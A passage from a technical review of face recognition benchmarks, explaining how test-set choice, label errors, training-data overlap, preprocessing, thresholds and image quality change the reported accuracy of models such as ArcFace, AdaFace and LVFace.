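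The non-mated pairs in LFW are also easy, because two people picked at random often differ in age, sex and general appearance. The LFW home page links to a variant called FGLFW, which replaces these pairs with 3,000 pairs of lookalikes that people selected. Its creators argue that a determined impostor would look for a victim who resembles them.

LFW's own home page doesn't recommend the dataset for checking products. It says that LFW is too small to show that software "has been thoroughly tested", that it has few photographs with poor lighting, extreme poses or low resolution, and that results on pairs are a poor guide to results in a database search.

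### Test sets that vary pose and age

Four later test sets use LFW's scoring method but have harder pairs. The table lists them with three larger sets that are scored differently. The sizes come from Deng and colleagues and from *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026).

| Test set | Main difficulty | Size of the test | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
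| LFW | Ordinary variation in news photographs | 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs | Accuracy |
| CPLFW | Pose | 3,000 and 3,000 | Accuracy |
| CFP-FP | Frontal view against profile | 3,500 and 3,500 | Accuracy |
| CALFW | Age | 3,000 and 3,000 | Accuracy |
| AgeDB-30 | Age gaps of about 30 years | 3,000 and 3,000 | Accuracy |
| MegaFace | Very large gallery | 100,000 probes, 1 million other photographs | Share of searches with the right person first, or true accept rate (TAR) |
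| IJB-B | Stills mixed with video frames | 10,270 mated and 8 million non-mated comparisons | TAR |
| IJB-C | As IJB-B, with more people and more hidden faces | 19,557 and 15.6 million | TAR |

CPLFW and CALFW use the same people as LFW. Borsukiewicz and colleagues explain that CALFW corrects a weakness in LFW's original pairs. In LFW, the average age difference is 4.9 years in mated pairs (same person) and 14.9 years in non-mated pairs (different people), so a model can score well partly by using age. In CALFW the averages are 16.6 and 16.1 years, so the age difference is almost no help in telling mated pairs from non-mated ones.

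People also find the pairs in CALFW and CPLFW harder than those in LFW. Deng and colleagues list an accuracy of 97.3% for individual human judges on LFW, but 82.3% on CALFW and 81.2% on CPLFW. ArcFace scored 95.45% on CALFW and 92.08% on CPLFW.

All four sets share LFW's limitation on false matches. Each has only 3,000 or 3,500 non-mated pairs, which is too few to measure a false match rate much below 1 in 1,000, however hard the pairs are.

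### MegaFace before and after label cleaning

MegaFace tests whether a model can find a person among many others. The probes are 100,000 photographs of 530 people, and the gallery contains a million photographs of 690,000 other people, called distractors. One score is the share of searches that rank the right person first. The other is the true accept rate (TAR), the share of same-person pairs that the model matches, measured at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million different-person pairs.

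Deng and colleagues noticed that the search scores were much lower than the TARs, checked the whole collection by hand and found many wrong labels. For example, if one of the 530 people also appears among the distractors under another name, a model that ranks that photograph first is marked wrong. After they corrected the labels, ArcFace's search score rose from 81.03% to 98.35%, so about nine tenths of its apparent errors came from wrong labels. Its TAR rose much less, from 96.98% to 98.48%.

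Wrong labels also distorted comparisons between models. On the original labels, an ArcFace network trained on a much smaller collection scored 3.5 percentage points below the one trained on the large collection. On the corrected labels, the gap was 6.6 points. CosFace's published search score of 82.72% was higher than ArcFace's, but when Deng and colleagues retrained CosFace on ArcFace's training data and used the corrected labels, it scored 97.91%, slightly below ArcFace. A MegaFace score of 98% is therefore comparable only with other scores on the corrected version, and a table that mixes the two versions can't be used to rank models reliably.

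### True accept rate at a fixed false accept rate

IJB-B and IJB-C compare sets of images, called templates, instead of single photographs. A template can contain stills and video frames of the same person, and Deng and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all its images. Averaging probably makes the task easier than comparing two single frames, so these scores don't apply directly to a search with one poor image.

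The usual score is the TAR at a stated false accept rate (FAR), which is another name for the FMR. The tester sets the threshold so that the chosen fraction of non-mated comparisons score at or above it, then measures the share of mated comparisons that do. Papers write an FAR of one in 10,000 as 10⁻⁴ or 1e-4. A TAR can't be interpreted without its FAR, because lowering the threshold raises both.

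IJB-C has enough non-mated comparisons to measure much lower FARs than LFW can. An FAR of one in 10,000 allows about 1,560 false matches, and one in 100,000 allows about 156. One in a million allows only about 16, so a few wrong labels can move the threshold. FaceNet's developers saw this kind of problem on a set of personal photographs, where the TAR dropped sharply at FARs below one in 10,000, which they attributed to wrong labels.

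The next table gives scores for ArcFace and three later models. *LVFace* (2025) introduced a large transformer of the same name, *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) introduced a family of small networks for mobile devices, and *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) introduced DQM-Face, which adjusts its training margins to image quality. The table also includes an ArcFace network that Linghu and colleagues trained as a baseline. The last column converts each TAR into the approximate number of mated comparisons missed.

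| Model | FAR | TAR on IJB-C | Missed, out of 19,557 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, original | 1 in 10,000 | 95.6% | 860 |
| FaceLiVTv2-S | 1 in 10,000 | 95.99% | 780 |
| DQM-Face | 1 in 10,000 | 96.58% | 670 |
| LVFace-B | 1 in 10,000 | 97.70% | 450 |
| ArcFace, retrained by Linghu and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 | 91.68% | 1,630 |
| DQM-Face | 1 in 100,000 | 94.83% | 1,010 |
| LVFace-B | 1 in 100,000 | 97.00% | 590 |

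These differences involve hundreds of comparisons, rather than the handful on LFW. Sampling error on a TAR of 96% to 98% is about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points either way, again assuming the comparisons are independent. LVFace's lead over the original ArcFace is well outside that range. FaceLiVTv2-S's lead is close to it, but even matching the original ArcFace is a good result for a small mobile network.

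*Learning to Attract and Repel* describes DQM-Face's results on IJB-B and IJB-C as state of the art, yet LVFace had higher IJB-C scores a year earlier at both FARs. "State of the art" often means the best result in a paper's own table. DQM-Face's lower scores don't mean its method is worse than LVFace's, since scores also depend on the network and the training data.

The chosen FAR also affects how large an improvement looks. *Learning to Attract and Repel* lists ArcFace's IJB-C score as 95.74% at a FAR of one in 10,000 and 92.69% at one in 100,000. DQM-Face scores 0.8 percentage points higher at the first rate and 2.1 higher at the second.

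### How rankings change

*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AdaFace network trained on 12 million photographs. AdaFace came out four years after ArcFace, but this network scored 99.78% on LFW, below ArcFace's original figure.

| Test set | ArcFace accuracy | AdaFace accuracy | ArcFace errors | AdaFace errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.83% | 99.78% | 10 | 13 |
| AgeDB-30 | 98.15% | 98.02% | 111 | 119 |
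| CALFW | 95.45% | 95.97% | 273 | 242 |
| CFP-FP | 98.37% | 99.13% | 114 | 61 |
| CPLFW | 92.08% | 94.30% | 475 | 342 |

Choosing by LFW score would favor ArcFace over AdaFace by three pairs, but ArcFace makes 133 more errors on CPLFW. AdaFace is clearly better on the two sets that vary pose, while each model does better on one of the two age sets.

*DenseFace* mainly proposes replacing the cosine score with one that accounts for how crowded the embedding space is around each face. With a fast version of this score and no change to the network, AdaFace classified three more pairs correctly on LFW, reaching 99.83%, exactly ArcFace's figure. On CFP-FP it classified about 12 fewer correctly, falling from 99.13% to 98.96%.

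Bultygov and colleagues also tested the network, with the ordinary cosine score, on a much larger set of about 57,000 mated and 824 million non-mated pairs, formed by comparing all the photographs in a collection balanced by ethnicity. The TAR was 97.84% at an FAR of one in 100,000 and 94.72% at one in a million. At the stricter rate, the network missed about one mated pair in 19, although it gets only about one LFW pair in 460 wrong.

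Linghu and colleagues compared ArcFace with two other training methods, DeFT and RamFace+, on the same type of network, and the ranking on LFW was reversed on IJB-C. On LFW, DeFT came first with 99.72%, followed by ArcFace with 99.67% and RamFace+ with 99.63%. On IJB-C, at an FAR of one in 100,000, RamFace+ led with 91.14%, followed by ArcFace with 90.88% and DeFT with 90.53%. The IJB-C order deserves more weight because first and last place on LFW differ by only about five pairs.

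Some reversals in ranking are too small to be meaningful. On IJB-C, the "B" version of LVFace beats the larger "L" version by 0.04 percentage points at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and loses by 0.02 points at one in 100,000. These gaps amount to about eight and four of the 19,557 same-person comparisons.

Over a wider range of models, the test sets' rankings agree much better. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran 24 models on the seven sets other than MegaFace and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When they ranked models by false non-match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, each set's average correlation with the other six was between 0.89 and 0.97, and LFW's was the lowest. When they set the threshold just high enough to exclude every false match, the averages fell to between 0.58 and 0.78. That threshold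 depends on the most similar pair of images of different people in each set, so the ranking depends partly on luck.

The 24 models included a FaceNet network trained on a fairly small collection and seven networks trained only on computer-generated faces. Almost any test can separate weak models like these from strong ones, which raises the correlations. The correlations are probably lower among the best few models, which are the ones buyers usually choose from.

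### Test sets that still separate models

Wu and colleagues trained and tested fifteen networks with the same code, so their results can be used to compare the test sets directly. The table shows the lowest and highest scores on each set. Wu and colleagues built two of the sets, Hadrian and Eclipse, which have 6,000 pairs each.

| Test set | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
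| LFW | 99.73% | 99.82% | 5 |
| CALFW | 95.97% | 96.18% | 13 |
| AgeDB-30 | 97.60% | 98.43% | 50 |
| CFP-FP | 98.40% | 99.23% | 58 |
| CPLFW | 92.95% | 95.05% | 126 |
| Eclipse | 81.27% | 83.95% | 161 |
| Hadrian | 90.20% | 95.65% | 327 |

CALFW is now almost as poor as LFW for telling good models apart. Every network gets about 4% of its pairs wrong, and ArcFace had already reached 95.45% in 2018. Perhaps many of the pairs they get wrong are mislabelled or too hard for any current model.

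Models still score differently on CPLFW, although much of the difference comes from their training data. Among networks trained on the same data, accuracy varied across the five loss functions by at most 0.6 percentage points on CPLFW, compared with up to 2.1 on Hadrian.

Hadrian and Eclipse use good-quality, nominally frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions. In Hadrian, the mated pairs show a man with and without a full beard, and the non-mated pairs show two bearded men. In Eclipse, the mated pairs combine an overexposed photograph with an underexposed one, and the non-mated pairs have similar exposure. When Wu and colleagues instead drew pairs at random from the same source, all fifteen networks scored at least 99.78%, so the choice of pairs accounts for nearly all of the difficulty.

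Wu and colleagues used an ArcFace network to find the most difficult pairs for Eclipse. An accuracy of 82% on that set is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't mean a model would misjudge 18% of badly exposed photographs in practice.

Computer-generated faces could provide larger tests without using photographs of real people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tried 12 such collections. Two of them, MorphFace and Vec2Face, produced rankings of the 24 models similar to those from the real sets, with an average correlation of 0.87 over four measures of error. ControlFace10k, which its creators designed specifically for testing, had an average correlation of −0.52, so weaker models tended to rank above stronger ones.

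## Checking that a comparison is fair to each model

Tables of results often name each model after its loss function, which gives the loss credit for the whole system. Deng and colleagues used the ArcFace loss to train the same 100-layer network design separately on eight collections of photographs, producing eight models that a table could list as "ArcFace". On the IJB-C test set, at a false accept rate (FAR) of one in 100,000, the worst of these models matched 59% of mated pairs and the best matched 96%.

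### Training sets and wrong labels

The table shows five of the eight collections, with two scores on IJB-C for each.

| Training set | People | Photographs | TAR at an FAR of 1 in 100,000 | Searches that rank the right person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,000 | 0.5 million | 69.6% | 88.1% |
| VGGFace2 | 9,000 | 3.3 million | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| MS1MV2 | 85,000 | 5.8 million | 93.2% | 95.7% |
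| MS1MV3 | 93,000 | 5.2 million | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| IBUG-500K | 493,000 | 12 million | 96.1% | 97.2% |

VGGFace2 has about as many people as CASIA-WebFace and more than six times as many photographs. The network trained on VGGFace2 ranks the right person first more often but matches fewer pairs of photographs of the same person at a strict threshold, so which training set looks better depends on the score.

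MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million web photographs of 100,000 celebrities. An estimated 47% to 54% of the original labels are wrong. Wrong labels reduce accuracy because the ArcFace loss pulls each photograph towards the centre for its labelled name. With a 50-layer network, Deng and colleagues measured a TAR of 90.3% after training on the original collection and 96.5% after training on MS1MV3, both at an FAR of one in 10,000. Giving each name three centres, so that mislabelled photographs could gather around a separate centre, raised the TAR for the model trained on the original collection to 93.7%. Discarding the photographs far from the main centre and retraining raised it to 95.9%.

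Newer training collections are larger. Glint360K extends MS1MV2 to 17 million photographs of 360,000 people. WebFace42M has 42 million photographs of about 2 million people, which software selected from 260 million raw photographs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) lists published results in which a 100-layer network's TAR on IJB-C is 96.0% when trained on MS1MV2 and 97.7% when trained on WebFace42M.

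An old baseline can make a new model look better than it is. On IJB-C, at an FAR of one in 10,000, LVFace-B scores 2.1 percentage points higher than ArcFace did in its original paper. Deng and colleagues later used the same loss and a network of the same depth, and reached 96.8% by training on MS1MV3 and 97.3% by training on IBUG-500K. LVFace-B's lead over the IBUG-500K result is only 0.4 points.

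Further cleaning of the training data now changes accuracy very little. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, searched MS1MV3 for remaining faults. They found 1,887 people whose photographs were split between two or more labels, about 51,000 images that did not show a real person, such as cartoons and statues, and many near-duplicates. Removing the near-duplicates cut the collection by 15% and raised average accuracy on five test sets from 97.20% to 97.27%. Removing the same number of photographs at random gave 97.18%. The clearer benefit was that the network needed about 24% fewer training steps to match the original result.

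### Network size and random variation

Network size usually matters less than the training set, unless one of the networks is very small. Trained on MS1MV3 with the ArcFace loss, Deng and colleagues' 50-layer network scored 96.5% on IJB-C and their 100-layer network scored 96.8%. On a harder test, at an FAR of one in 100 million, the 100-layer network matched 92.8% of mated pairs, while a small network designed for limited computing power matched 86.4%.

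In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 models, one for each combination of three network depths, three losses, five numbers of people in the training set and four lengths of training. Verification errors generally fell as the number of people rose, with smaller gains beyond 100,000. Among models trained on the same number of people, deeper networks reduced errors only slightly.

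Training also starts from random settings, so two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models, but few papers report more than one run. Dias and colleagues trained each version of their network twice. On the age-gap test AgeDB-30, the standard deviation between runs on the unmodified data was 0.16 percentage points, or nearly 10 of the 6,000 pairs. Two runs give only a rough estimate, but ArcFace's eight-pair lead over AdaFace on that test could easily come from chance in training.

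### Preparing the faces

Better detection and alignment removed about two thirds of FaceNet's errors on LFW, so two models that receive different crops are not on equal terms. Smaller differences in preparation matter too. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, list several between well-known papers:

- Most methods alter training photographs only by mirroring some of them. AdaFace also changes colours, crops at random and lowers the resolution.
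- MagFace and AdaFace read the colour channels in the order blue, green, red, while other methods use red, green, blue.
- MagFace scales pixel values differently from the others.
- Most papers add together the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image before comparing faces. MagFace uses the original photograph alone.

Using the mirror image of each face as well as the original can decide how models rank. Wu and colleagues retrained one network on the same training set with six different loss functions. Adding the mirror image raised average accuracy for all six, by up to 0.17 percentage points, equal to the gap between the best and worst losses.

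In a fair test, each model receives images with the crop, colour order and pixel scaling that its developers used. Mistakes are easy to miss because a network given a face with red and blue swapped still returns an embedding, with no error message. Ready-cropped test sets can also contain faults. Wu and colleagues found images with no face in a widely distributed copy of the pose test CPLFW.

### People who appear in both training and test sets

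Training and test sets often consist of celebrity photographs from the web, so the same people appear in both. Wu and colleagues found that 47% of the people in the LFW test (2,009) were also in the training set MS1MV2, which contained exact or near duplicates of 384 LFW images.

To measure the effect of having LFW people in the training data, Wu and colleagues trained each of the six losses on two versions of MS1MV2. The first left out the LFW people. The second kept them, dropped an equal number of other labels, and merged labels that belonged to the same person. Averaged over the six losses, models trained on the second version scored less than 0.01 percentage points higher on LFW, 0.14 higher on CPLFW and about 0.6 higher on LFW faces with artificial masks. The paper's summary row gives slightly different gaps because it nearly repeats the scores for CosFace. Some of these gains may come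 from merging the labels. When Wu and colleagues kept the LFW people but didn't merge the labels, the average over LFW, CPLFW and CALFW was no higher than without those people.

At strict thresholds the effect can be much larger. Dai and colleagues tested a large transformer, trained on WebFace42M, on the people in MS1MV3. They first used a separate network to look for those people in WebFace42M, and it flagged 89% of them at a threshold set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of absent people. They then compared the transformer's results for everyone with its results for the roughly 10,000 people left after removing flagged people and duplicates.

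| False match rate (FMR) | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, people not found in training set | Rise in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 0.010 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 0.079 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 0.188 |

Training pushes apart the embeddings of different people in the training set, so very few pairs of these people get high similarity scores. When a test includes those people, the tester can set a lower threshold for the same false match rate, and more mated pairs pass it. Among people the network has never seen, some pairs of strangers still score highly, so the tester has to raise the threshold to exclude them.

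A random sample of the same size gave almost the same FNMR as the full set, so the smaller number of people doesn't explain the increase. But the people missing from WebFace42M may differ in other ways, such as having worse photographs or more wrong labels, which would raise the error rate regardless of overlap. The 14-fold increase at one in a million is therefore probably an upper estimate of the effect of overlap. It also comes from a test in which nearly nine in ten people were in the training set. Dai and colleagues put the overlap between IJB-C and WebFace42M at about 10%, even though WebFace's creators had tried to remove it, so the effect there is likely to be smaller.

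Overlap also changes the gap between models. At an FMR of one in a million, a public 50-layer network's FNMR was 3.2 times the transformer's on the full set, but only 1.5 times on the unseen people. The transformer was still ahead, but by much less than in the usual kind of test.

### Using a threshold on other people and photographs

A default threshold comes from particular test photographs, so its FMR can change when the people or photographs change. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the transformer had an FMR of one in a million at a cosine threshold of 0.339 on the full MS1MV3 set. Suppose a developer ships that threshold and a customer uses it on people who resemble the unseen group.

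At a threshold of 0.339, the transformer rejects 4.72% of that group's mated pairs. At the threshold that gives the group an FMR of one in 100,000, it rejects 4.49%, so that threshold must be just below 0.339. The customer therefore gets an FMR of almost one in 100,000, nearly ten times what the developer promised. To reach one in a million, the customer would have to raise the threshold to 0.527 and accept an FNMR of 19%.

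Using one model's threshold with another is even riskier. Dai and colleagues took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, searched for each among the other 2 million or so, and recorded the highest similarity score. With an ArcFace network trained on Glint360K, the median was 0.40. At a threshold of 0.35, which the surveillance system City Sentinel uses with ArcFace embeddings, more than half of these searches would return a stranger. With the transformer, the median was 0.31, so well under half would return a stranger at that threshold. Part of this difference arises because the transformer was trained on images of these people.

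The choice of photographs can change the FNMR even when the threshold barely changes. In another test by Dai and colleagues, a 100-layer ArcFace network had an FNMR of 18.5% at an FMR of one in a million when they picked four photographs of each person at random. When they took the first four on file, which tended to look more alike, the FNMR was 0.85%, though the threshold differed by only 0.009.

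To compare two models fairly, a tester should run both on the same pairs and set each model's threshold so that both have the same false match rate. If both models use the same cosine threshold, the one that tends to give higher scores will miss fewer mated pairs and make more false matches, regardless of which model is better.

### Comparing losses on the same data and network

Several studies have changed only the loss, including the ArcFace paper by Deng and colleagues and the test of six losses above by Wu and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Study on Loss Functions for Cross-Factor Face Recognition* (Hsu, Wu and Yap, 2020) compared five losses, and *ExpFace* (Zheng, 2025) compared three established losses with a new one on three training sets. The IJB-C figures below are TARs at an FAR of one in 10,000.

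| Study | Network depth and training set | Test | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 50 layers, CASIA-WebFace | CFP-FP | 94.38% | 95.44% | 95.56% |
| Hsu and colleagues | 100 layers, cleaned MS-Celeb-1M | IJB-C | 86.1% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 layers, MS1MV2 | Average of five sets | 97.04% | 97.14% | 97.14% |
| Zheng | 50 layers, CASIA-WebFace | IJB-C | 78.38% | 80.01% | 79.96% |
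| Zheng | 50 layers, MS1MV3 | IJB-C | 96.39% | 96.68% | 96.66% |
| Zheng | 50 layers, WebFace4M | IJB-C | 96.67% | 96.80% | 96.95% |

In Zheng's results, the three losses differ by about 0.3 percentage points on each of the larger training sets, while moving ArcFace from CASIA-WebFace to MS1MV3 adds 16.7 points. ArcFace and CosFace score almost the same in every study except the one by Hsu and colleagues, where ArcFace leads by 3.4 points. But their ArcFace network scored 2 points below the one in the original paper, so they may not have trained every loss equally well. Their table also labels its strictest FAR 0.0001%, or one in a million, but the percent sign is probably a mistake, because the same column includes ArcFace's published score for an FAR of one in 10,000.

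Even when the network and data are the same, a fair comparison also depends on the training schedule. Deng and colleagues, who developed ArcFace, trained a 50-layer ArcFace network on CASIA-WebFace that scored 95.6% on CFP-FP. Zheng trained one with the same depth, data, margin and scale, and it scored 90.6%. Deng and colleagues went through the photographs 32 times, while Zheng went through them 20 times, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Zheng's new loss, ExpFace, scored 93.1%, which is higher than Zheng's ArcFace network but lower than the one Deng and colleagues trained. Developers have more reason to tune their own loss carefully than to tune the baseline.

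The best loss may also depend on the network. The small mobile network FaceLiVTv2 scored higher when trained with CosFace than with ArcFace on nearly every test set, by about 0.8 points on both CPLFW and CFP-FP.

Most of these comparisons leave out FaceNet's triplet loss. ArcFace's published LFW score is 12 pairs better than FaceNet's. When Deng and colleagues tested the two losses themselves, using the same network and training on CASIA-WebFace, the gap was 33 pairs. On that evidence, ArcFace's lead grows when the data and network are equal, probably because FaceNet's much larger private training set had made up for a weaker loss.

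However, the triplet loss in that test used angles instead of FaceNet's squared distances. It also did worse than even the plain softmax loss, which suggests that it may have been poorly tuned. CASIA-WebFace is also small, and in Zheng's results the gaps between losses shrank on larger sets. Hsu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Zheng all left out the triplet loss, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap would remain on a modern training set.

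### What "FaceNet" and "ArcFace" refer to in a test

Google kept FaceNet private, so a test that lists it today nearly always uses an open reimplementation. The most popular reimplementations don't use FaceNet's triplet loss. David Sandberg's version, which many software packages have copied or converted, was trained as a classifier with a softmax loss, on either CASIA-WebFace or VGGFace2. It shares little with Google's model beyond the name and the general idea of an embedding.

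This makes many comparisons of "FaceNet" with "ArcFace" hard to interpret. If the FaceNet model was trained on CASIA-WebFace and the ArcFace model on MS1MV3, much of the gap will come from the training sets. Even with the ArcFace loss, training on CASIA-WebFace gave a TAR 26 points lower than training on MS1MV3 in the first table of this section. Such a test can still help someone choose between two particular model files, but it is almost no evidence about triplet losses or Google's model.

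Files called ArcFace also vary. *face-recognition-resnet100-arcface-onnx* documents a widely distributed version for Intel's OpenVINO software. Its LFW accuracy is 99.68% (19 errors), compared with 99.83% (10 errors) in the ArcFace paper. The documentation doesn't name the training set or explain the difference, but it does state that the original file expects colours in red, green, blue order and the converted file expects blue, green, red. Dai and colleagues checked two other public 100-layer ArcFace networks before using them, and both reached 99.82%.

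LFW is still useful for catching setup mistakes, although it can't separate good models. If a downloaded model scores well below its documented LFW score, the tester has probably made a mistake in cropping, colour order or pixel scaling. A report should identify the exact model file, its training set and the code that prepared the faces.

### NIST's tests of submitted algorithms

NIST, the US standards institute, avoids several of these problems in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which it called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023. Developers send compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers. The test images come from government sources, such as visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots, and NIST doesn't give them to developers.

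Developers never see NIST's test images, so they can't train on them, remove awkward ones or choose a threshold to suit them. NIST also works out the threshold for each algorithm from its scores on non-mated pairs, so a badly chosen default doesn't affect the result. Each algorithm does its own face detection and alignment, so the result covers the whole system. The training and test data could still include some of the same people, since a developer might have other photographs of them, but celebrity collections from the web are unlikely to contain many visa applicants.

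NIST's ranking is of little use for judging a downloaded model, because each result is for one submitted version of one developer's software. Many entries are commercial products with private training data, and one that uses the ArcFace loss may have nothing else in common with a public ArcFace model. WebFace's creators, for example, submitted a 200-layer network. Dai and colleagues report that its FNMR at an FMR of one in a million was 0.34% on visa photographs and 0.88% on border photographs. Someone who downloads a 50-layer network trained on part of WebFace can't claim those figures, even though the two models' training data is related.

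The same caution applies when a seller quotes a NIST result for a product. The seller may have submitted a larger and slower algorithm than the one in the product, or may have changed the software since the test. A buyer should ask for the name and date of the submission and for written confirmation that the product contains the version NIST tested.

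## Testing on the kind of images the system will see

The type of photograph can change an error rate more than the choice between two good models. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports NIST's searches of a gallery of 12 million people's mugshots. With good mugshots as probes, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. Error rates were often above 20%, even for the more accurate algorithms, when NIST searched photographs from registered-traveller kiosks against visa-style portraits. The kiosk photographs were not intended for face recognition, and the algorithms struggled with faces cut off at the edge of the picture or tilted well down.

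The galleries differed too, so the probes may not explain the whole gap. Within a single algorithm, the 200-layer WebFace network described earlier, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was about 2.6 times as high on border photographs as on visa photographs at the same false match rate (FMR). NIST still ranks algorithms separately by image type. In August, for example, the supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in mugshot searches and, separately, in visa-border searches.

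A poor photograph usually lowers the similarity scores between images of the same person, so the system misses more matches at the same threshold. Sometimes it also raises the scores between images of different people, which causes false matches.

### Low resolution and blur

Shrinking a good photograph raises the error rate only slightly at first. Hurtik and Sochor tested ArcFace on face crops of several sizes from Color FERET, a set of 11,335 studio photographs of 994 people. The equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal, was 0.04% for crops of 112 by 112 pixels and 0.09% for crops of 64 by 64.

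Faces from surveillance cameras are often small, blurred and noisy, so tests on them can't separate the effects of blur and low resolution. Together, these mainly cause missed matches. Hsu and colleagues tested ArcFace on SCface, using pictures of 43 people taken 1, 2.6 and 4.2 metres from the camera. It matched 74.3% of the 688 pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the 27,090 pairs showing different people. The table gives this error rate as 0.001%, but that would be about a quarter of one pair, so the percent sign seems to be a mistake, as it is in the paper's IJB-C results. After further training on photographs shrunk to as little as 14 by 14 pixels, ArcFace matched 79.1% of the same-person pairs.

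Hsu and colleagues recommend SphereFace for low-resolution images because it led at two looser thresholds after the extra training. The evidence for this is weak. At an FMR of one in 100, SphereFace led ArcFace by one percentage point, or about seven pairs, but at one in 1,000 ArcFace led by 4.4 points.

### Surveillance-quality test sets

In *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, Dilaver and Riggan (2026) compared results on ordinary and surveillance-quality images. The table shows results for one AdaFace transformer, which they had fine-tuned on TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution faces.

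| Test set | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | Pairs judged correctly | 99.79% |
| IJB-C | Mated pairs matched at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 95.86% |
| TinyFace | Searches that rank the right person first | 75.86% |
| SurvFace | Searches that rank the right person first | 19.94% |
| SurvFace | People found at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 10% | 6.72% |

SurvFace uses poor surveillance images for both the gallery and the probes. The last row is the closest to an automatic system. At a threshold where one in ten searches for people not in the gallery wrongly returned a match, the model missed 93% of the people who were in it.

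The choice of loss function makes little difference on TinyFace. *FaceMoE* (2026) lists three 50-layer networks trained on the same 4 million photographs. AdaFace ranked the right person first in 73.5% of searches, ArcFace in 73.0% and CosFace in 72.7%. Fine-tuning on poor images doesn't reliably help. When the researchers fine-tuned an ArcFace transformer on TinyFace's own 7,804 training images, its score fell from 73.3% to 71.1%. They attribute this to the network losing some of what it had learned from good photographs.

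TinyFace scores from different papers are hard to compare. The small mobile network FaceLiVTv2-S slightly beat the original ArcFace on IJB-C, yet *FaceLiVTv2* lists its TinyFace score as only 47.8%. Some of the gap between 47.8% and 73% may come from how each team prepared the faces. According to *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), scores from papers that align faces differently can differ by tens of points.

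High-quality gallery photographs help a great deal. IJB-S has surveillance videos of 202 people, filmed from various heights and distances. Kim and colleagues list results for networks trained on WebFace4M. With high-quality gallery photographs, ArcFace ranked the right person first in 69% of searches and AdaFace in 70%. When the gallery also came from surveillance video, *FaceMoE* gives scores of 32% and 35%. The networks may differ, since *FaceMoE* lists its versions as fine-tuned on another surveillance set. At an FPIR of 1%, these versions found only about 5% of the people in the gallery.

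### Compression

Heavy compression mainly causes missed matches, because it removes detail that distinguishes one face from another. Hurtik and Sochor compressed 112-pixel Color FERET crops to 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough for a barcode on an identity document. They compared these with uncompressed crops, using about 96,000 same-person pairs and 5 million different-person pairs. The table gives the EER for four models on the same images.

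| Model | Uncompressed | WebP, 1,024 bytes | WebP, 512 bytes | JPEG, 1,024 bytes | JPEG, 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.46% | 0.25% | 33.4% |
| TopoFR-R100 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.46% | 0.33% | 27.6% |
| LVFace-L | 0.25% | 0.41% | 1.09% | 0.74% | 18.1% |
| EdgeFace-XS | 0.39% | 0.61% | 1.57% | 0.97% | 29.1% |

JPEG is usable at 1,024 bytes but almost useless at 512. Hurtik and Sochor also used a separate commercial model to compare 64 face images with their own 512-byte JPEGs. The median cosine similarity was 0.07, about the same as for two different people. WebP, a newer format, works much better at the same size.

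The ranking of models changes with compression. LVFace-L's equal error rate is about six times ArcFace's on uncompressed crops, but about half of ArcFace's on 512-byte JPEGs. Tests on studio portraits can also underestimate the errors on other photographs. With 512-byte WebP files and a false match rate of one in 10,000, the false non-match rate was 6.0% on the studio portraits in Color FERET and 24.3% on a set of everyday photographs.

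### Pose and lighting

When someone turns their head, similarity scores between images of the same person fall and the system misses more matches. On CFP-FP, which compares frontal views with profiles, the original ArcFace network's error rate was nearly ten times its rate on LFW. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, calls the range of conditions in which the software should work its "capture envelope". His limits for the head are 5 degrees of turn to either side, 5 degrees up or down and 8 degrees of sideways tilt.

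Leading algorithms can work far outside those limits. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched the gallery with ten algorithms. A photograph of him in full profile brought up the portrait in first place with a high score, and so did one with his head pitched by 55 degrees. Other photographs failed, and one left the portrait outside the top 50. One man's photographs can't give an error rate. Grother's graphs show FMR rising as the head turns, so pose also causes some false matches.

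Lighting can cause both kinds of error. In the Eclipse test described earlier, the mated pairs differ in exposure, which lowers their scores, while the non-mated pairs have similar exposure, which may make strangers look more alike. Every network misjudged at least 16% of these deliberately hard pairs, but the accuracy figures don't show how many of the errors were of each kind.

### Covered faces

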